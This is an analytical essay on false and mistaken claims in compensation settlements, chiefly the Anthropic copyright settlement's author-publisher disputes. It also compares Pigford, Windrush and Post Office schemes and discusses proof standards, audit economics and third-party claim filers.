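Payment accounts are harder to disguise because a fraudster has to collect the money somewhere. But the man charged in New York allegedly spread his 437 Vimeo payments over 227 accounts, fewer than two per account, and a married couple sharing an account could easily produce the same pattern. Across all 107 settlements, his roughly 480 accounts would have received about 56 payments each. An administrator that checks only its own settlement would miss this, but a payment company that serves many administrators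 could find it.

Clusters of claims would cause particular trouble in a creator scheme. A publisher, literary agent or collecting society that files for 5,000 books does so from one office and asks for payment into one account. A filter designed for consumer settlements would flag these filers, who account for much of the Anthropic settlement's high claim rate. The operator would have to verify them separately before applying a limit to everyone else.

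Email addresses are a weaker sign of fraud. Digital Disbursements treats newly created and foreign email domains as suspicious. Once administrators began to notice these domains, many fraudsters moved to Hotmail and Outlook, where they could create addresses in bulk. Claims from those two services rose from 63,243 in 2021 to 52.7 million in 2023, but the company concedes that some honest claimants still use them. Foreign domains would be an especially poor test for a scheme that pays authors around the world.

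Software can also check the claimant's identity against public or commercial records. ClaimScore classed 67% of the fraud it identified in 2024 as identities that matched no real person, which such a check should catch. Another 26% mixed real and invented details, and the remaining 7% came from people who claimed repeatedly using variations of their own details. Partly real identities are harder to reject because an honest claimant who has recently moved or changed their name may also match only in part.

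Where claimants must upload documents, software checks them for near-copies and inconsistencies. National Law Review's *Administration at Scale* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a phone bill that lists an iPhone model not yet on sale on the date of the bill. The article promotes these tools, but this check is sensible. Searching for near-copies is riskier because genuine bills from one company look alike, and so do contracts from one publisher.

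The share of flagged claimants who are honest depends on how common fraud is. Suppose a test flags 95% of false claims and 5% of honest ones. In a scheme with 10,000 honest claims and 100 false ones, it would flag 500 honest claims and 95 false ones, so about five in six flagged claimants would be honest. An operator with a closed list should therefore respond to a flag by asking the claimant a question rather than rejecting the claim. In the Grande settlement, over 99% of the claims the same test flagged would have been invalid. Even in a settlement flooded with false claims, honest claimants need a way to dispute a rejection. According to its website, the Juul settlement let claimants dispute decisions until 23 December 2024, about two months after the first payments went out.

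The other main method is to match claims against a list of known class members. The emailed numbers in *Opperman* worked this way, since a stranger could not easily guess one. But honest people may be missing from the list or may have lost the notice. Grande had postal addresses for about 202,000 customers and email addresses for about 194,000, but someone who bought the serum in a shop might be on neither list.

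Administrators often add a second route for such people, and fraudsters can use it too. Artsana's buyers could enter the code from their notice. Those without a notice could instead give two details of the purchase, according to Hip2Save's *Have You Purchased a Chicco KidFit Booster Seat?* One option was the model and colour, and another was the shop and month of purchase. Anyone could copy a model and colour from an online shop, or make up a shop and month. Most of the millions of excess claims probably came through this second route.

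Matching also fails when a fraudster uses the name of someone on the list. The administrator can make this fraud harder by writing to the contact details it already holds as well as those on the claim form, and by pausing any payment whose destination changes late. In the New York case, according to Claims Journal, the man allegedly waited until the administrator approved a claim, then changed the address so that the cheque came to his home.

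## Wrong claims on real works

The Anthropic settlement covers a closed list of works, so nobody could claim an invented book, but people could still claim more of a real one than they were owed. In early September 2026, the administrator sent each claimant a form showing who else had claimed their books and for what share. Authors found that publishers had claimed money for books they no longer held the rights to, and that literary agents had filed claims. One author found that a stranger had claimed all of their listed titles.

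Wrong claims on real books look alike on the form because each gives a name, a book and a percentage that is too high. They differ in what the claimant knew. Some are honest errors that better records would have prevented. Some are opportunistic, made by people who have a real connection to the book but choose the interpretation of their rights that pays most, knowing that others are at least as plausible. Others are attempted theft by people who know they have no right to the money. The administrator cannot see what a claimant knew, but it can see whether they withdraw the claim when the author produces a contract.

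### What authors found

Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, a running account built from authors' reports, lists 28 publishers and imprints that authors accused of claiming 50% or 100% of books whose rights had returned to the author. One author found 16 such books and another found 11. A second list has 23 publishers and imprints that reportedly claimed 100% of books still in print, where the default split would give them half. Both lists are based on complaints, and some of the publishers' claims may be right. Wizards of the Coast is on the second list, but it owns about 400 of the books outright.

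Several publishers blamed the bulk claim form. The chief executive of Kensington Publishing said that the company had misunderstood it and that authors would get their 50%. By 10 September, the administrator was emailing authors that certain publishers had meant to choose the default and that it was changing their claims. HarperCollins corrected claims on books whose rights had reverted to authors at its Harlequin imprint. George Sandison of Titan Books said he had tried to remove reverted titles from the company's bulk claim and wanted to fix any that remained, but first had to identify them.

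Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, told The New York Times that she did not see "an attempted grab by publishers", according to Jordan News' *Authors Object to Publishers' Claims Over Shares of Anthropic Settlement*. For the in-print books, the evidence mostly supports her. Many publishers made the same mistake at once, as one would expect with a confusing form, and some errors favored authors. Shelley Powers, an author who kept a diary of the process in Burningbird's *Anthropic Author Class Action Settlement*, found that the administrator had recorded her as claiming 100% of several books, although she and her publisher both wanted an equal split.

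The claims on reverted books probably come from poor records, since a confusing form doesn't explain them. Some may be valid, because they depend on who held the rights in August 2022. But a publisher that claims its whole catalogue without checking keeps the extra money unless the author notices and complains, so it has little reason to check even if it doesn't intend to cheat.

In one morning, five authors told Writer Beware that six literary agencies were listed to receive between 15% and 25% of their payments. Agents don't own rights in the books they sell, and the Authors Guild says that an agent who believes a commission is due must seek it from the author. But several agencies then said they had claimed nothing, so the party named on a wrong claim may not be the one who filed it. Dystel, Goderich & Bourret had no claim number and so could not look up what someone had filed in its name.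 One agent said publishers had copied the payee from the clause in each contract that sends the author's income through the agency.

Educational publishers claimed large shares deliberately. Authors with Wiley and Pearson reported claims of 75% to 90%, and *Next Steps in Bartz v Anthropic Settlement* (2026), from the Textbook & Academic Authors Association, mentions claims of up to 100%. The publishers base their share on the royalty rate in the contract. Courtney Milan, a novelist whose advice Powers quotes, argues that the money is compensation for infringement, not a royalty on sales, so an author whose contract has no split for infringement cases should dispute the claim. Both positions are arguable. A 100% claim on a book that still earns its author royalties is much weaker, because the court-approved *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* (2025) treats a publisher with all the rights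 as sole owner only if it owes no royalties to anyone.

The label "education work" also matters a great deal because it removes the default split. An author of several titles in the *For Dummies* series, commenting on Writer Beware, said that Wiley was claiming 90% on the ground that the books are instructive. The author replied that ordinary bookshops sell them. The plan defines education works as those published by education publishers, and education publishers as specialists in teaching material sold through educational and professional markets. Wiley can rely on the reference to teaching material, and the author on the reference to markets. The wording does not settle whether Wiley's claim is opportunism, as it looks to the author, or contract interpretation, as it looks to the publisher.

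The case that looks most like theft is an individual who claimed 100% of several titles by an author who had never heard of them. Writer Beware thought this person was probably a scammer. An unfamiliar name doesn't prove theft, though. A company the author doesn't recognise may have bought the assets of a defunct publisher. One reader of the blog traced an unknown co-author to a misspelling of their editor's name, which a pirate site had once listed alongside theirs. But a misspelling is unlikely to attach the same unknown person to several titles by one author.

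### How a dispute runs

When someone files a claim, the administrator notifies the other known owners. Under the plan, they have 70 days to file too, or until the general deadline if that is later. Owners who don't file cannot challenge the share the filer gave them, so they depend on the filer's honesty.

The administrator then combines the claims and shows them to everyone who filed, as it did in September. Claimants log in to a portal with a number and PIN. For each disputed book, they can choose the default split, enter their own percentages or withdraw. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Allocation and Payment Summary Portal*, they also mark every other name on the claim as a rightsholder, not a rightsholder, a duplicate or unknown. They may attach documents, and they sign by typing their name.

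The claimants then try to agree among themselves. They initially had 30 days, which the class lawyers told TAA was "more a guide than a rule", and the period became 60 days in September. If they can't agree, the administrator contacts both sides and tries to broker a deal. Its staff review all corrections by hand, according to a Publishers Lunch report that Writer Beware cited in November.

The special master decides any remaining disputes. Alsup (2025), in *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master*, allowed the special master to order a limited exchange of documents when clearly needed. He also refused to pay the class lawyers' candidate $1,000 an hour, pointing out that another lawyer would do the job for $500.

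In the same order, Alsup ruled that claimants cannot obtain the positions taken or decisions reached on other books in the settlement. This keeps each dispute small but favours parties with many disputes. An educational publisher can make the same argument against hundreds of authors, who must each answer it without knowing whether it succeeded before. The Authors Guild partly offsets this by offering to represent its members before the special master, so some authors will have a lawyer who has already seen the argument.

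While a book is in dispute, nobody is paid for it and its share stays in an interest-bearing account. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives a final count of 449,731 claimed books, up from 440,490 in April, but no count of the disputed ones.

On 13 November, the administrator told claimants which of their books it would pay for in the first round. They had until 20 November to object, and an objection from any one claimant removed the book from that round.

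### Corrections that did not seem to hold

Many authors complained that the portal still showed the old figures after they had corrected a claim. Powers changed several of her books to the default split, which should have ended the disagreement, but the portal still showed her claiming 100%. The administrator told her that one column keeps the figures that started the dispute, and that it would update the percentages only after receiving and reviewing everyone's submissions. It said that if she had seen a page marked "Success", it had received her correction.

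On 1 October, seven of her books were still listed as disputed, although she and her publisher had both told the administrator that they agreed. She emailed a list of questions and said she might go to the court. The administrator's chief executive replied within three days with the status of every book (Powers, 2026, *Anthropic Settlement*). The corrections had gone through and several of the books were no longer in dispute, but the portal did not show this, and her publisher had not known either.

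So at least some of the complaints were about a display that didn't update. This was less serious than losing corrections, but it led people to keep submitting the same changes. One of them, who writes Writer Beware, asked why nobody had mentioned the manual review at the start. Claimants also could not see each other's changes, which made it hard to negotiate.

Other problems were in the records. On 30 September, the administrator moved some books from agreement into disagreement because several people had filed default claims for the same ownership interest. The check makes sense when two companies both claim to be the publisher, but Powers feared it would also catch ordinary co-authors. Powers wrote in November that one of her books had gone into dispute solely because of confusion over names. On another, a single person's name appeared in four spellings. For self-published co-authors,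 the default sent half the money to a publisher that didn't exist, so they had to enter the percentages by hand and explain why.

### What a baseless claim can extract

A dispute costs an honest claimant something even if they are certain to win. Suppose an author spends seven hours on forms, emails and phone calls, and values their time at $50 an hour. They also wait six months for a $2,200 instalment that would have paid off a loan at 5% interest. The time is worth $350 and the delay costs about $55 in interest, so the dispute costs them roughly $400.

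An author who considers only the money should then give up any amount below $400, or about 13% of a $3,000 award, rather than fight for it. If 1,000 baseless claims each extracted $400 this way, the claimants would make $400,000 without winning a dispute. Economists call this a hold-up, in which one side can block a payment and charge the other to unblock it.

More generally, if *x* is the amount a false claimant asks for, *q* the author's chance of winning and *c* the cost of contesting, it pays to contest only when *q* × *x* is greater than *c*. An author who can't find the letter returning their rights, and so has an even chance of winning, is better off conceding a claim of up to $800. The table applies the simple case to the claims that authors reported in September.

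| Claim on a $3,000 award | Author's loss if the claim stands |
|---|---|
| Publisher claims 100% of an in-print book | $1,500 |
| Publisher claims 50% of a reverted book | $1,500 |
| Educational publisher claims 90%, against an equal split | $1,200 |
| Agent claims 15%, all from the author's side | $450 |
| Stranger claims 100% of a self-published book | $3,000 |

Most of these claims are well worth contesting at a cost of $400. The exception is the agent's 15%, which is almost exactly at the break-even point, and the author may also want to stay on good terms with the agent. A calculating thief would therefore claim a tenth of many books, unlike the stranger, whose claim to 100% of every title gave the author no reason to concede.

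The $400,000 is an upper limit because many authors would fight on principle. To concede to a stranger, an author must also mark them as a rightsholder and sign the form, which an honest person may refuse to do. Ignoring the dispute doesn't release the money. Hold-up is more of a danger with claimants who have some connection to the book, since an author can give a former publisher a share without feeling that they have signed a lie. Authors with one or two books are the most exposed. An author with 16 reverted books, each with a publisher claiming half, has $24,000 at stake and can make much the same case for all of them.

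The administrator has some control over *c*. If an author can settle a dispute in half an hour by uploading one letter, the claimant can extract almost nothing. Each correction that doesn't show up and each unanswered email raises the amount an author would sensibly pay to end the dispute.

A scheme can also make false claims unprofitable by charging the claimant a penalty *k* for each claim that fails. If a fraction *g* of authors concede *x*, false claims lose money on average when *k* is greater than *g* × *x* / (1 − *g*). With *x* at $400, a penalty of about $45 is enough if one author in ten concedes, but it has to be more than $400 if half of them do. The rules that claimants have seen include no such penalty. Even a small penalty would have to spare honest mistakes, for instance by applying only to claimants who maintain a claim before the special master without any supporting document.

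The settlement does discourage false claims in two other ways. Alsup required class members to sign their claims personally. Then, in *Further Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice* (Alsup, 2025), he rejected a proposal to identify recipients only by number and ordered a public record of payments by legal name and copyright registration. Anyone who takes money for a book they don't own will be listed next to it. This should worry a publisher or agent more than a thief with a false identity. It also affects honest authors who write under a pen name, because they must accept that their real name will become public if they are paid.

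Paying out the undisputed share would weaken hold-up without punishing anyone. If a publisher claims 50% of a book and the author claims 100%, they agree that at least half belongs to the author. The plan keeps funds "subject to a dispute" in reserve, which seems to allow this, but in practice the administrator holds back the whole payment. When a co-owner is missing, it already pays the known claimants and holds back the rest. Doing the same in disputes would get the author $1,101.78 of the first instalment at once. It wouldn't help against a stranger who claims everything, because then all the money is disputed.

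### False owners whom nobody challenges

The stranger's claim was discovered because the author had also filed and so received the form. A false claimant would rather be the only one to file, and earlier frauds on royalty systems show how much money that can bring in.

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with registered recordings and lets whoever registered a recording collect the advertising money. Two men operating as MediaMuv falsely claimed the rights to more than 50,000 songs, and from 2017 they collected over $20 million. They looked for recordings whose musicians were not yet collecting anything, so often no rival claim triggered a dispute. Both men pleaded guilty in federal court in Arizona.

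Raul Galaz defrauded an older scheme, in which US cable companies pay royalties for retransmitting broadcast programmes and the programmes' owners file for a share. He invented companies and used them to claim royalties on real programmes, and he pleaded guilty to mail fraud in 2002. He knew how the scheme worked because he also ran a business filing claims for genuine owners.

In the Anthropic settlement, the equivalent target is a listed book that no real owner has claimed. If nobody answers the administrator's notice, the portal would show the book as undisputed, and an heir's first chance to learn that a stranger had taken the money might be the public record of payments.

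## Proof, and what it costs honest claimants

A scheme could protect an absent heir by demanding more proof from everyone who files, but the heir would then have to provide it too. Any check can fail by letting through a false claim, or by refusing a true one or deterring its owner from filing. Testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2016) defines accuracy as awarding compensation "when and only when" the consumer has a valid claim, which covers both errors.

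Stricter proof requirements usually exclude more false claims but also more honest ones, because honest claimants have often lost the documents they need. Suppose a $10 million fund has 10,000 honest claimants. With light requirements, it accepts all of their claims and half of the false ones. With strict requirements, it accepts 80% of the honest claims and 5% of the false ones.

| False claims filed | Proof | Honest claims accepted | False claims accepted | Payment per claim |
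|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Light | 10,000 | 500 | $952 |
| 1,000 | Strict | 8,000 | 50 | $1,242 |
| 500,000 | Light | 10,000 | 250,000 | $38 |
| 500,000 | Strict | 8,000 | 25,000 | $303 |

With 1,000 false claims, strict proof keeps about $414,000 from cheats, but it also costs 2,000 honest owners $1.9 million, which goes to the other 8,000. The average payment to honest owners, including those refused, rises by $42, from $952 to $994, but one in five gets nothing. Those refused are mostly people with poor records, such as heirs. With 500,000 false claims, strict proof raises the average from $38 to $242 and is clearly worthwhile. Light proof is therefore much safer with a closed list of works, which limits the number of false claims.

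Few others have a financial reason to help claimants who are wrongly refused. In a fixed fund, the money those claimants would have received goes to the other claimants, and in a per-claim deal the defendant keeps it.

### When the threat of an audit is enough

A scheme can pay on a signed statement and audit only some of the claims. Let *G* be what a cheat gains from a false claim, *F* the penalty if caught, *c* the cost of filing and *p* the chance of an audit. The cheat expects to make (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* − *c*. This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, when

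*p*(*G* + *F*) > *G* − *c*.

If a book pays $3,000, the penalty is $9,000 and filing costs nothing, the chance of an audit must exceed 3,000 / 12,000, or 25%, to make a false claim unprofitable on average. Tripling the penalty to $27,000 lowers this to 10%, and with no penalty the scheme would have to audit every claim. These figures assume that audits always expose false claims. If they expose only half, the scheme must audit twice as many claims.

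It also assumes that the scheme can find the cheat and collect from them. An identifiable publisher or author who cheats can lose the payment, pay a fine and face prosecution for perjury. An invented person can't pay a fine, so *F* is zero. If the audit comes after the payment, the money is gone as well, and no number of audits will deter the fraud.

If a scheme checks a claim before paying, it can at least withhold the payment *G*. The condition for deterrence then becomes *p* > 1 − *c*/*G*, so a cheat who spends $1 on a $3,000 claim is deterred only if the scheme checks more than 99.9% of claims. Even if a forged document costs $100, the scheme has to check about 97%. Random audits can therefore control publishers and authors, but a scheme has to verify the identity of nearly everyone before it pays them.

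### When a burdensome form helps

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that making a benefit tedious to obtain can direct it to the right people. This works if the burden deters those who shouldn't receive the money more than those who should. A long queue, for instance, may discourage people with well-paid work more than people without it.

Online claim forms often burden honest claimants more than fraudsters. A two-hour form costs an author $100 if they value their time at $50 an hour, but a bot can complete it in seconds. A useful proof requirement is easy for the owner to meet but hard for an impostor. Entering a code mailed to the address in a publisher's records takes an author a minute, but an impostor would have to intercept the letter.

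Honest owners will file when the payment, multiplied by their chance of acceptance, is worth more than their time. If their time is worth $30 an hour, a ten-minute form costs them $5, which hardly matters to a novelist owed $1,500 but cancels out a $5 payment for a photograph. The same form is also harder for some people than others. A publisher has staff to complete it, while an elderly heir may need help to understand the questions.

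Henrik Kleven and Wojciech Kopczuk (2011) treated complexity as a by-product of screening. Closer investigation separates deserving from undeserving applicants more accurately, but it also makes applying harder, so some deserving people give up. In their model, even the best programme a government can afford may miss some deserving people and pay some undeserving ones. A low claim rate therefore doesn't by itself prove that a scheme requires too much of claimants. It matters more who is missing. If they are mainly the people with the least time or the worst records, the burden is excluding the wrong people.

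### What ordinary settlements show

The median claim rate of 9% in the FTC study came mostly from settlements that required little from claimants. Of the 58 claim forms staff examined, more than half required only details a claimant could easily remember or look up, such as a current address or a driving licence number. Only 5%, or about three forms, required something as hard to provide as an original receipt or a notary's stamp. Administrators approved 86% of the claims they received.

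In that study, proof had no statistically significant link with claim rates, but this is weak evidence that proof does no harm. Claim rates were 27.3 percentage points lower under the most difficult requirements than under the easiest, and the difference narrowly missed the usual test of significance (*p* = 0.06). That estimate rests on about three settlements, and a fall of 27 points is hard to take literally when the median rate is 9%. The staff acknowledged that the analysis, with 51 settlements and 17 variables, may have been too small to detect real effects.

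Another US agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found a much clearer pattern. Claim rates were nearly 90% lower in settlements that required documentary proof, according to a JD Supra article on the bureau's study. The article uses the bureau's data to argue against class actions, but the bureau favoured them, which makes the figure more credible. Settlements that require documents may differ in other ways too, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap.

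Requiring a signed declaration seems to deter far fewer people from claiming. About half of the forms in the FTC sample required claimants to sign under penalty of perjury, and the claim rate in those settlements was 2.8 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Honest claimants can also fail a check after they have filed. In *Class Action Administration Challenges, Part 1*, FRT, a company that files investors' claims in shareholder settlements, complains that some administrators now demand records from the custodian, the institution that holds the shares, for every claim. Administrators used to audit a small share of claims, often those with the largest losses. An administrator may reject a claim because the investor's broker labels a trade "buy" and the custodian labels it something else. FRT says rejection notices also give vague codes such as "D-17" and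 leave less time to reply.

FRT makes money by filing claims, and it does not say how many valid claims administrators rejected. It also blames cheaper rivals for careless claims that make administrators more suspicious of everyone. But such mismatches are plausible, and books would produce many of them, since a contract may name a company that has since merged and the author may publish under a pen name.

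### Pigford: light proof and an argument about fraud

In *Pigford v. Glickman*, Black farmers accused the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) of denying or delaying loans because of their race. According to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, the judge noted that the department had discriminated for decades, and that it had disbanded its civil rights office in 1983 and stopped responding to complaints. Many farmers had no documents, partly because so much time had passed and partly because the department had not processed their complaints.

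The 1999 settlement therefore offered two routes. Track A paid $50,000, plus debt and tax relief, to farmers who could show a reasonable basis for finding discrimination. Track B paid larger sums to farmers who could prove both discrimination and their actual losses on the balance of probabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pigford Cases*, 22,552 claimants chose Track A and only 169 chose Track B.

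Track A was less generous than it sounds. Claimants had to identify a white farmer in a similar position whom the department had treated better, and interest groups complained that farmers had poor access to the department's files. Adjudicators approved 69% of the claims. When 5,848 claimants challenged decisions, the court's monitor ordered half of those decisions re-examined. The deadline kept out far more people than the proof requirement did, since about 73,800 asked to file late and only 2,116 received permission.

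Congress gave these late filers another chance in 2008, which led to a second settlement of $1.25 billion, known as Pigford II. Its Track A no longer required a comparison with a white farmer. Claimants answered the form's questions and swore that their answers were true, and reviewers could consider only what the claimant had submitted. The department could not contest claims. In the first settlement it had responded to every claim, which cost it more than $48 million over ten years.

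People who suspected fraud could point to these rules and to the number of claimants. The farm census counted 33,250 farms with Black operators in 1982 and 18,451 in 1997, yet about 94,000 people tried to claim under the first settlement. Reviewers in Pigford II also noticed claims with similar wording or handwriting. GAO's *Civil Rights* (2012) reports that by October 2012 the reviewers had marked about 3,180 claims as possible fraud, roughly 8% of those filed. By September, they had requested more evidence only 21 times.

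The farmers' defenders dispute each point. The census counted one operator per farm, while the settlement also covered people who rented land, people who had tried to farm and been refused a loan, and the estates of the dead. Comparing claims with possible claimants gives good evidence of fraud only when both counts cover the same people, and here they didn't. Claims may have similar wording because one person helped several farmers. The settlement's ombudsman told GAO that every complaint of fraud he had received concerned fraud against claimants, not by them. This is weak evidence, because people who lie on their claims have no reason to report it to an ombudsman.

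GAO concluded that the controls in Pigford II gave reasonable assurance of catching invalid claims, but it criticised the lack of outside verification. It tested whether reviewers followed their procedures, not whether the farmers' accounts were true, so it could not tell how many false claims succeeded. The claims administrator expected to approve between 17,000 and 19,000 of about 34,000 complete claims, but the rejections don't show how many claims were dishonest, because a claim can also fail for lack of detail.

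The audit formula shows why a sworn statement was a weak safeguard here. If the only risk in falsely claiming $50,000 is an 8% chance of being flagged, the penalty must seem worse to a cheat than losing $575,000 to deter them. The prospect of prison might be enough for a farmer known in the county. But a careful liar probably wouldn't have been flagged at all, because the reviewers had nothing to check the story against.

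In the first settlement, the Treasury paid for any false claims. Pigford II had a fixed fund, so false claims could reduce what honest farmers received. If each successful claim cost $62,500, the combined cash and tax payment in the first settlement, 19,000 approvals would use about $1.19 billion of the $1.25 billion fund before legal fees and other costs.

Asking claimants for little proof was fair, because a strict standard would have let the department benefit from its own missing records. Claimants who wanted debt relief already had to authorise the department to release their loan records, and the reviewers could still have used those records to confirm a claim without treating a missing record as evidence against the farmer.

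Claimants who got through the process were also largely dissatisfied with the settlement's terms and how it was carried out, according to the Institute for Economic and Racial Equity's *New Report from the Pigford Project* (2024).

### Windrush: heavy proof and slow payment

The Windrush generation moved to Britain from Commonwealth countries, mainly in the Caribbean, between 1948 and 1973. From 2012, the policies of the Home Office, the interior ministry, required people to prove their immigration status to get jobs, housing and public services. Some of the Windrush generation were living in Britain legally but couldn't produce the documents. The government opened a compensation scheme for them in 2019.

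The scheme then asked these people for more documents. For some kinds of loss, the Home Office initially required proof "beyond reasonable doubt", the standard of a criminal trial, according to the National Audit Office's *Government's compensation and financial recognition schemes* (2026). During the first year, claims fell from about 200 a month to fewer than 50. The Home Office found that people didn't know about the scheme or trust it, and feared that applying might lead to immigration enforcement. They also thought the payments were too small and too unlikely to justify the effort.

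In October 2020, the Home Office lowered the standard of proof to the balance of probabilities for every kind of loss. In December, it raised the top award for the effect on a person's life from £10,000 to £100,000 and introduced an early payment of £10,000. Claims rose substantially only after the December announcement. Easier proof may have helped, but the timing suggests people responded at least as much to the size of the payments.

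By January 2026, after nearly seven years, the scheme had received 11,475 claims, between 79% and 100% of the number the Home Office expected. That suggests high take-up, but the total includes claims that led to no payment. Of 9,224 concluded claims, 3,148 led to a payment and 5,203, or 56%, ended in a "nil award", meaning the claimant was eligible to apply but not entitled to money. Claimants had asked for a first review in 28% of all cases.

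The Home Office says that many people who received nil awards had suffered no loss that the scheme covers. That is probably true of some, but there is also evidence that it refused good claims. One group representing claimants reported that the Home Office had rejected some claims, then paid them when solicitors submitted the same claims. The government's independent Windrush Commissioner plans to review a sample of nil awards, which should give a better idea of the error rate. When a peer asked about inconsistent decisions in June 2026, a minister replied that the scheme trained its caseworkers thoroughly, checked the quality of their decisions and had paid more than £127 million by March (Hansard, 2026).

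The scheme was also slow. Eligible claims took about 14 months on average in 2020 and five months in 2025, after the Home Office simplified its process and hired more caseworkers. Reforms announced in January 2026 gave priority to claimants over 75 and allowed advance payments of up to 75% during a review, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Greater, faster compensation for Windrush victims* (2026). Advance payments reduce the harm from slow checks even if the checks don't change.

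The Home Office now obtains tax and employment records from other departments, which have agreed to supply them within 30 days. Community groups say it still asks for too much proof where its own past failures left the records incomplete. The same objection persuaded the *Pigford* court to accept limited proof at the start.

### Four kinds of proof compared

Sworn statements are easy for honest people to provide and work best on claimants who have a reputation to lose. They do little to deter someone who has stolen or invented an identity, or a real person who expects nobody to check. They are somewhat more effective in a book settlement, because rival owners may know that a statement is false.

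Sampling suits publishers and others who file in bulk. Suppose a publisher claims 5,000 books and 250 of the claims are wrong. If the administrator checks 60 at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. It could then hold back payment for the whole catalogue until the publisher has checked the rest. The publisher would have a strong reason to look for reverted titles before filing, and the administrator wouldn't have to demand a contract for every book. Sampling works less well for individual authors, because one author's false claim isn't evidence about anyone else's.

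A scheme can also require more proof for larger amounts. Britain did this for post office operators whom the Post Office had wrongly held liable for losses because of faulty accounting software, Horizon. Under two of the compensation schemes, claimants can prove their identity and eligibility and take a fixed £75,000, or submit evidence of larger losses for a full assessment. In the scheme for people who had joined a group lawsuit, the average time from a complete claim to final payment was 24 working days for the fixed sum and 147 for a full assessment.

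Claims to the larger of the two schemes rose from 4,267 in October 2024 to 12,463 by January 2026. The National Audit Office links the rise to the fixed sum, but the 19,700 letters the Post Office sent about the offer from October to December 2024 probably account for part of it.

The government knowingly accepted a higher risk of fraud and overpayment to pay people faster. The average award after a full assessment was £58,000, so many people who took the fixed sum probably received more than an assessment would have given them. Taxpayers can absorb that cost more easily than other claimants could if the money came from a fixed fund.

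The default split in the Anthropic settlement already works this way, because owners who accept it send no documents. But a cheat can exploit any threshold by filing many claims just below it. A scheme for photographs that asks for proof only above $500 should therefore apply that threshold to each person or bank account, not to each picture.

Checking claims against records the scheme already holds can reduce both errors, because it adds no work for honest owners. The group lawsuit had a list of 492 eligible people, so the government didn't need to test their eligibility. A scheme can go further and send the money without any claim form. In the FTC sample, recipients cashed 55% of the cheques that settlements sent directly, while the average claim rate where people had to file was 4%. Public Citizen (2019), a consumer group, concluded from the study that settlements should avoid claim forms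 whenever possible. The comparison overstates the benefit of direct payment, because settlements can use it only when they have good records, but the gap is so wide that better records are unlikely to explain all of it.

In a creator scheme, direct payment would suit works whose owners have already been verified, for example as members of a collecting society. It is risky where the records are old, because the money may go to a publisher that returned the rights years ago. When the records conflict or run out, the scheme has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A publisher is more likely than an heir to have kept the contract and the letter returning the rights, so if both claim the same book, the scheme should require the publisher to produce those documents first.

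## Companies that file claims for a fee

Every document that a scheme requires creates work, and third-party filers offer to do that work for a share of the payment. Some recover money that the owner would not otherwise have received. Others charge a third of the payment to submit a form that the owner could have submitted for free.

### Three kinds of filer

Institutional recovery services work for pension funds, investment managers and large companies, which may be owed money from many settlements. They track the cases, assemble trading or purchase records and file under a formal agreement with each client. Lewis (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration*, counts them among the most reliable third parties that administrators deal with. Lewis writes for Kroll, which sells settlement administration and so has a reason to emphasize the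 problems that other filers cause.

Consumer apps look for settlements on a user's behalf. The user links an email or bank account, the app searches it for signs of eligibility, and the company earns a small fee or a percentage of any payment. Lewis accepts that many of these claims are valid. But the apps often rely on users to certify that they qualify, and a fraudster who signs up can hide among the honest users.

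Mass recruiters sign up as many claimants as they can by phone, post and advertising, often through partners who earn a commission. The recruiters usually charge 20% to 35% of the payment. Most of the court cases about filers concern mass recruiters.

Some companies instead buy claims outright or recruit people to opt out, which is a different business because the client gives up the settlement payment.

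### What a filer adds

The argument for filers starts from low claim rates. Someone who would have missed a $700 payment is better off with 65% of it than with nothing. But a filer also signs up people who would have claimed by themselves, and they lose the fee. If the filer charges a share *s* of each payment, and a share *a* of its clients would have filed anyway, the average gain per client, as a share of the payment, is

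(1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) − *as* = 1 − *a* − *s*.

When a company charges a 35% fee, its clients as a group gain if fewer than 65% of them would have filed without help. In a consumer settlement where 9% of people claim, almost any company charging that fee would leave its clients better off. The Anthropic settlement is different, because owners claimed more than 90% of the listed books. If nine in ten of a company's clients would have claimed anyway, any fee above 10% leaves them worse off as a group. A company that concentrated on heirs and defunct publishers would do better for its clients, since many of them would not have filed on their own.

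The formula leaves out the effect on other claimants. In a fixed fund, each new claimant's payment reduces everyone else's. Filers can therefore spread the fund among more people, but their fees reduce the total that claimants keep, unless unclaimed money would otherwise have gone back to the defendant. In a per-claim deal, the defendant pays for each additional claim, so claimants as a group gain.

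Filers also say that they win larger payments. Spectrum, which files claims for businesses, told a US court that most companies lack the expertise and time to find the records needed for a claim. That is plausible for a shareholder with thousands of trades, but less convincing when the administrator already has the records. Claims Compensation Bureau, believed to be the largest filer, worked on an earlier settlement with Visa and Mastercard that drew more than 815,000 claims. When a judge asked in 2014 what its clients had gained, the company had so far identified two cases in which it had won far more than the administrator's figure.

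### Why a filer submits doubtful claims

A company that takes a percentage of each payment earns more from every additional claim that succeeds and usually loses little on those that fail. As with bots, low filing costs make even unlikely claims profitable. If the fee is 25% of a $700 payment and adding a claim to a batch costs $1, the company profits on average from filing any claim with a better than 1 in 175 chance of success.

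The client has little reason to object, because a failed claim costs them nothing. An individual who files directly has the same incentives, but they know whether they bought the product or wrote the book, and they sign their own name. A company that files for 50,000 clients doesn't know whether each claim is true, and checking would cost money.

### Selling a free form to merchants

The longest record of how claim-filing companies behave comes from a lawsuit in which merchants accused Visa, Mastercard and several banks of fixing interchange fees, which are part of what a shop pays on each card transaction. In December 2013, Judge John Gleeson approved a settlement worth $5.7 billion after opt-outs, for a class of at least 12 million merchants.

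Most merchants would only have to sign and return a form. The administrator would calculate each claim from Visa's transaction data and post the form with the amount filled in. Filers began selling their help before the forms existed, as Gleeson (2014) described in *Memorandum and Order Containing Permanent Injunction*.

Managed Care Advisory Group (MCAG) worked through the companies that process merchants' card payments. Around 500,000 merchants received letters telling them that, unless they opted out, MCAG would file claims for them in return for an upfront fee and up to 20% of the payout. To opt out, they had to supply details such as a tax identification number, which some were unwilling to send to a company they did not know. One processor told the court that "this is the way business is done in this industry". Gleeson found that the merchants' contracts with their processors did not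 come close to authorising this, and he stopped the campaign in September 2013. He also feared a large number of duplicate claims from merchants who didn't know that someone had already filed for them.

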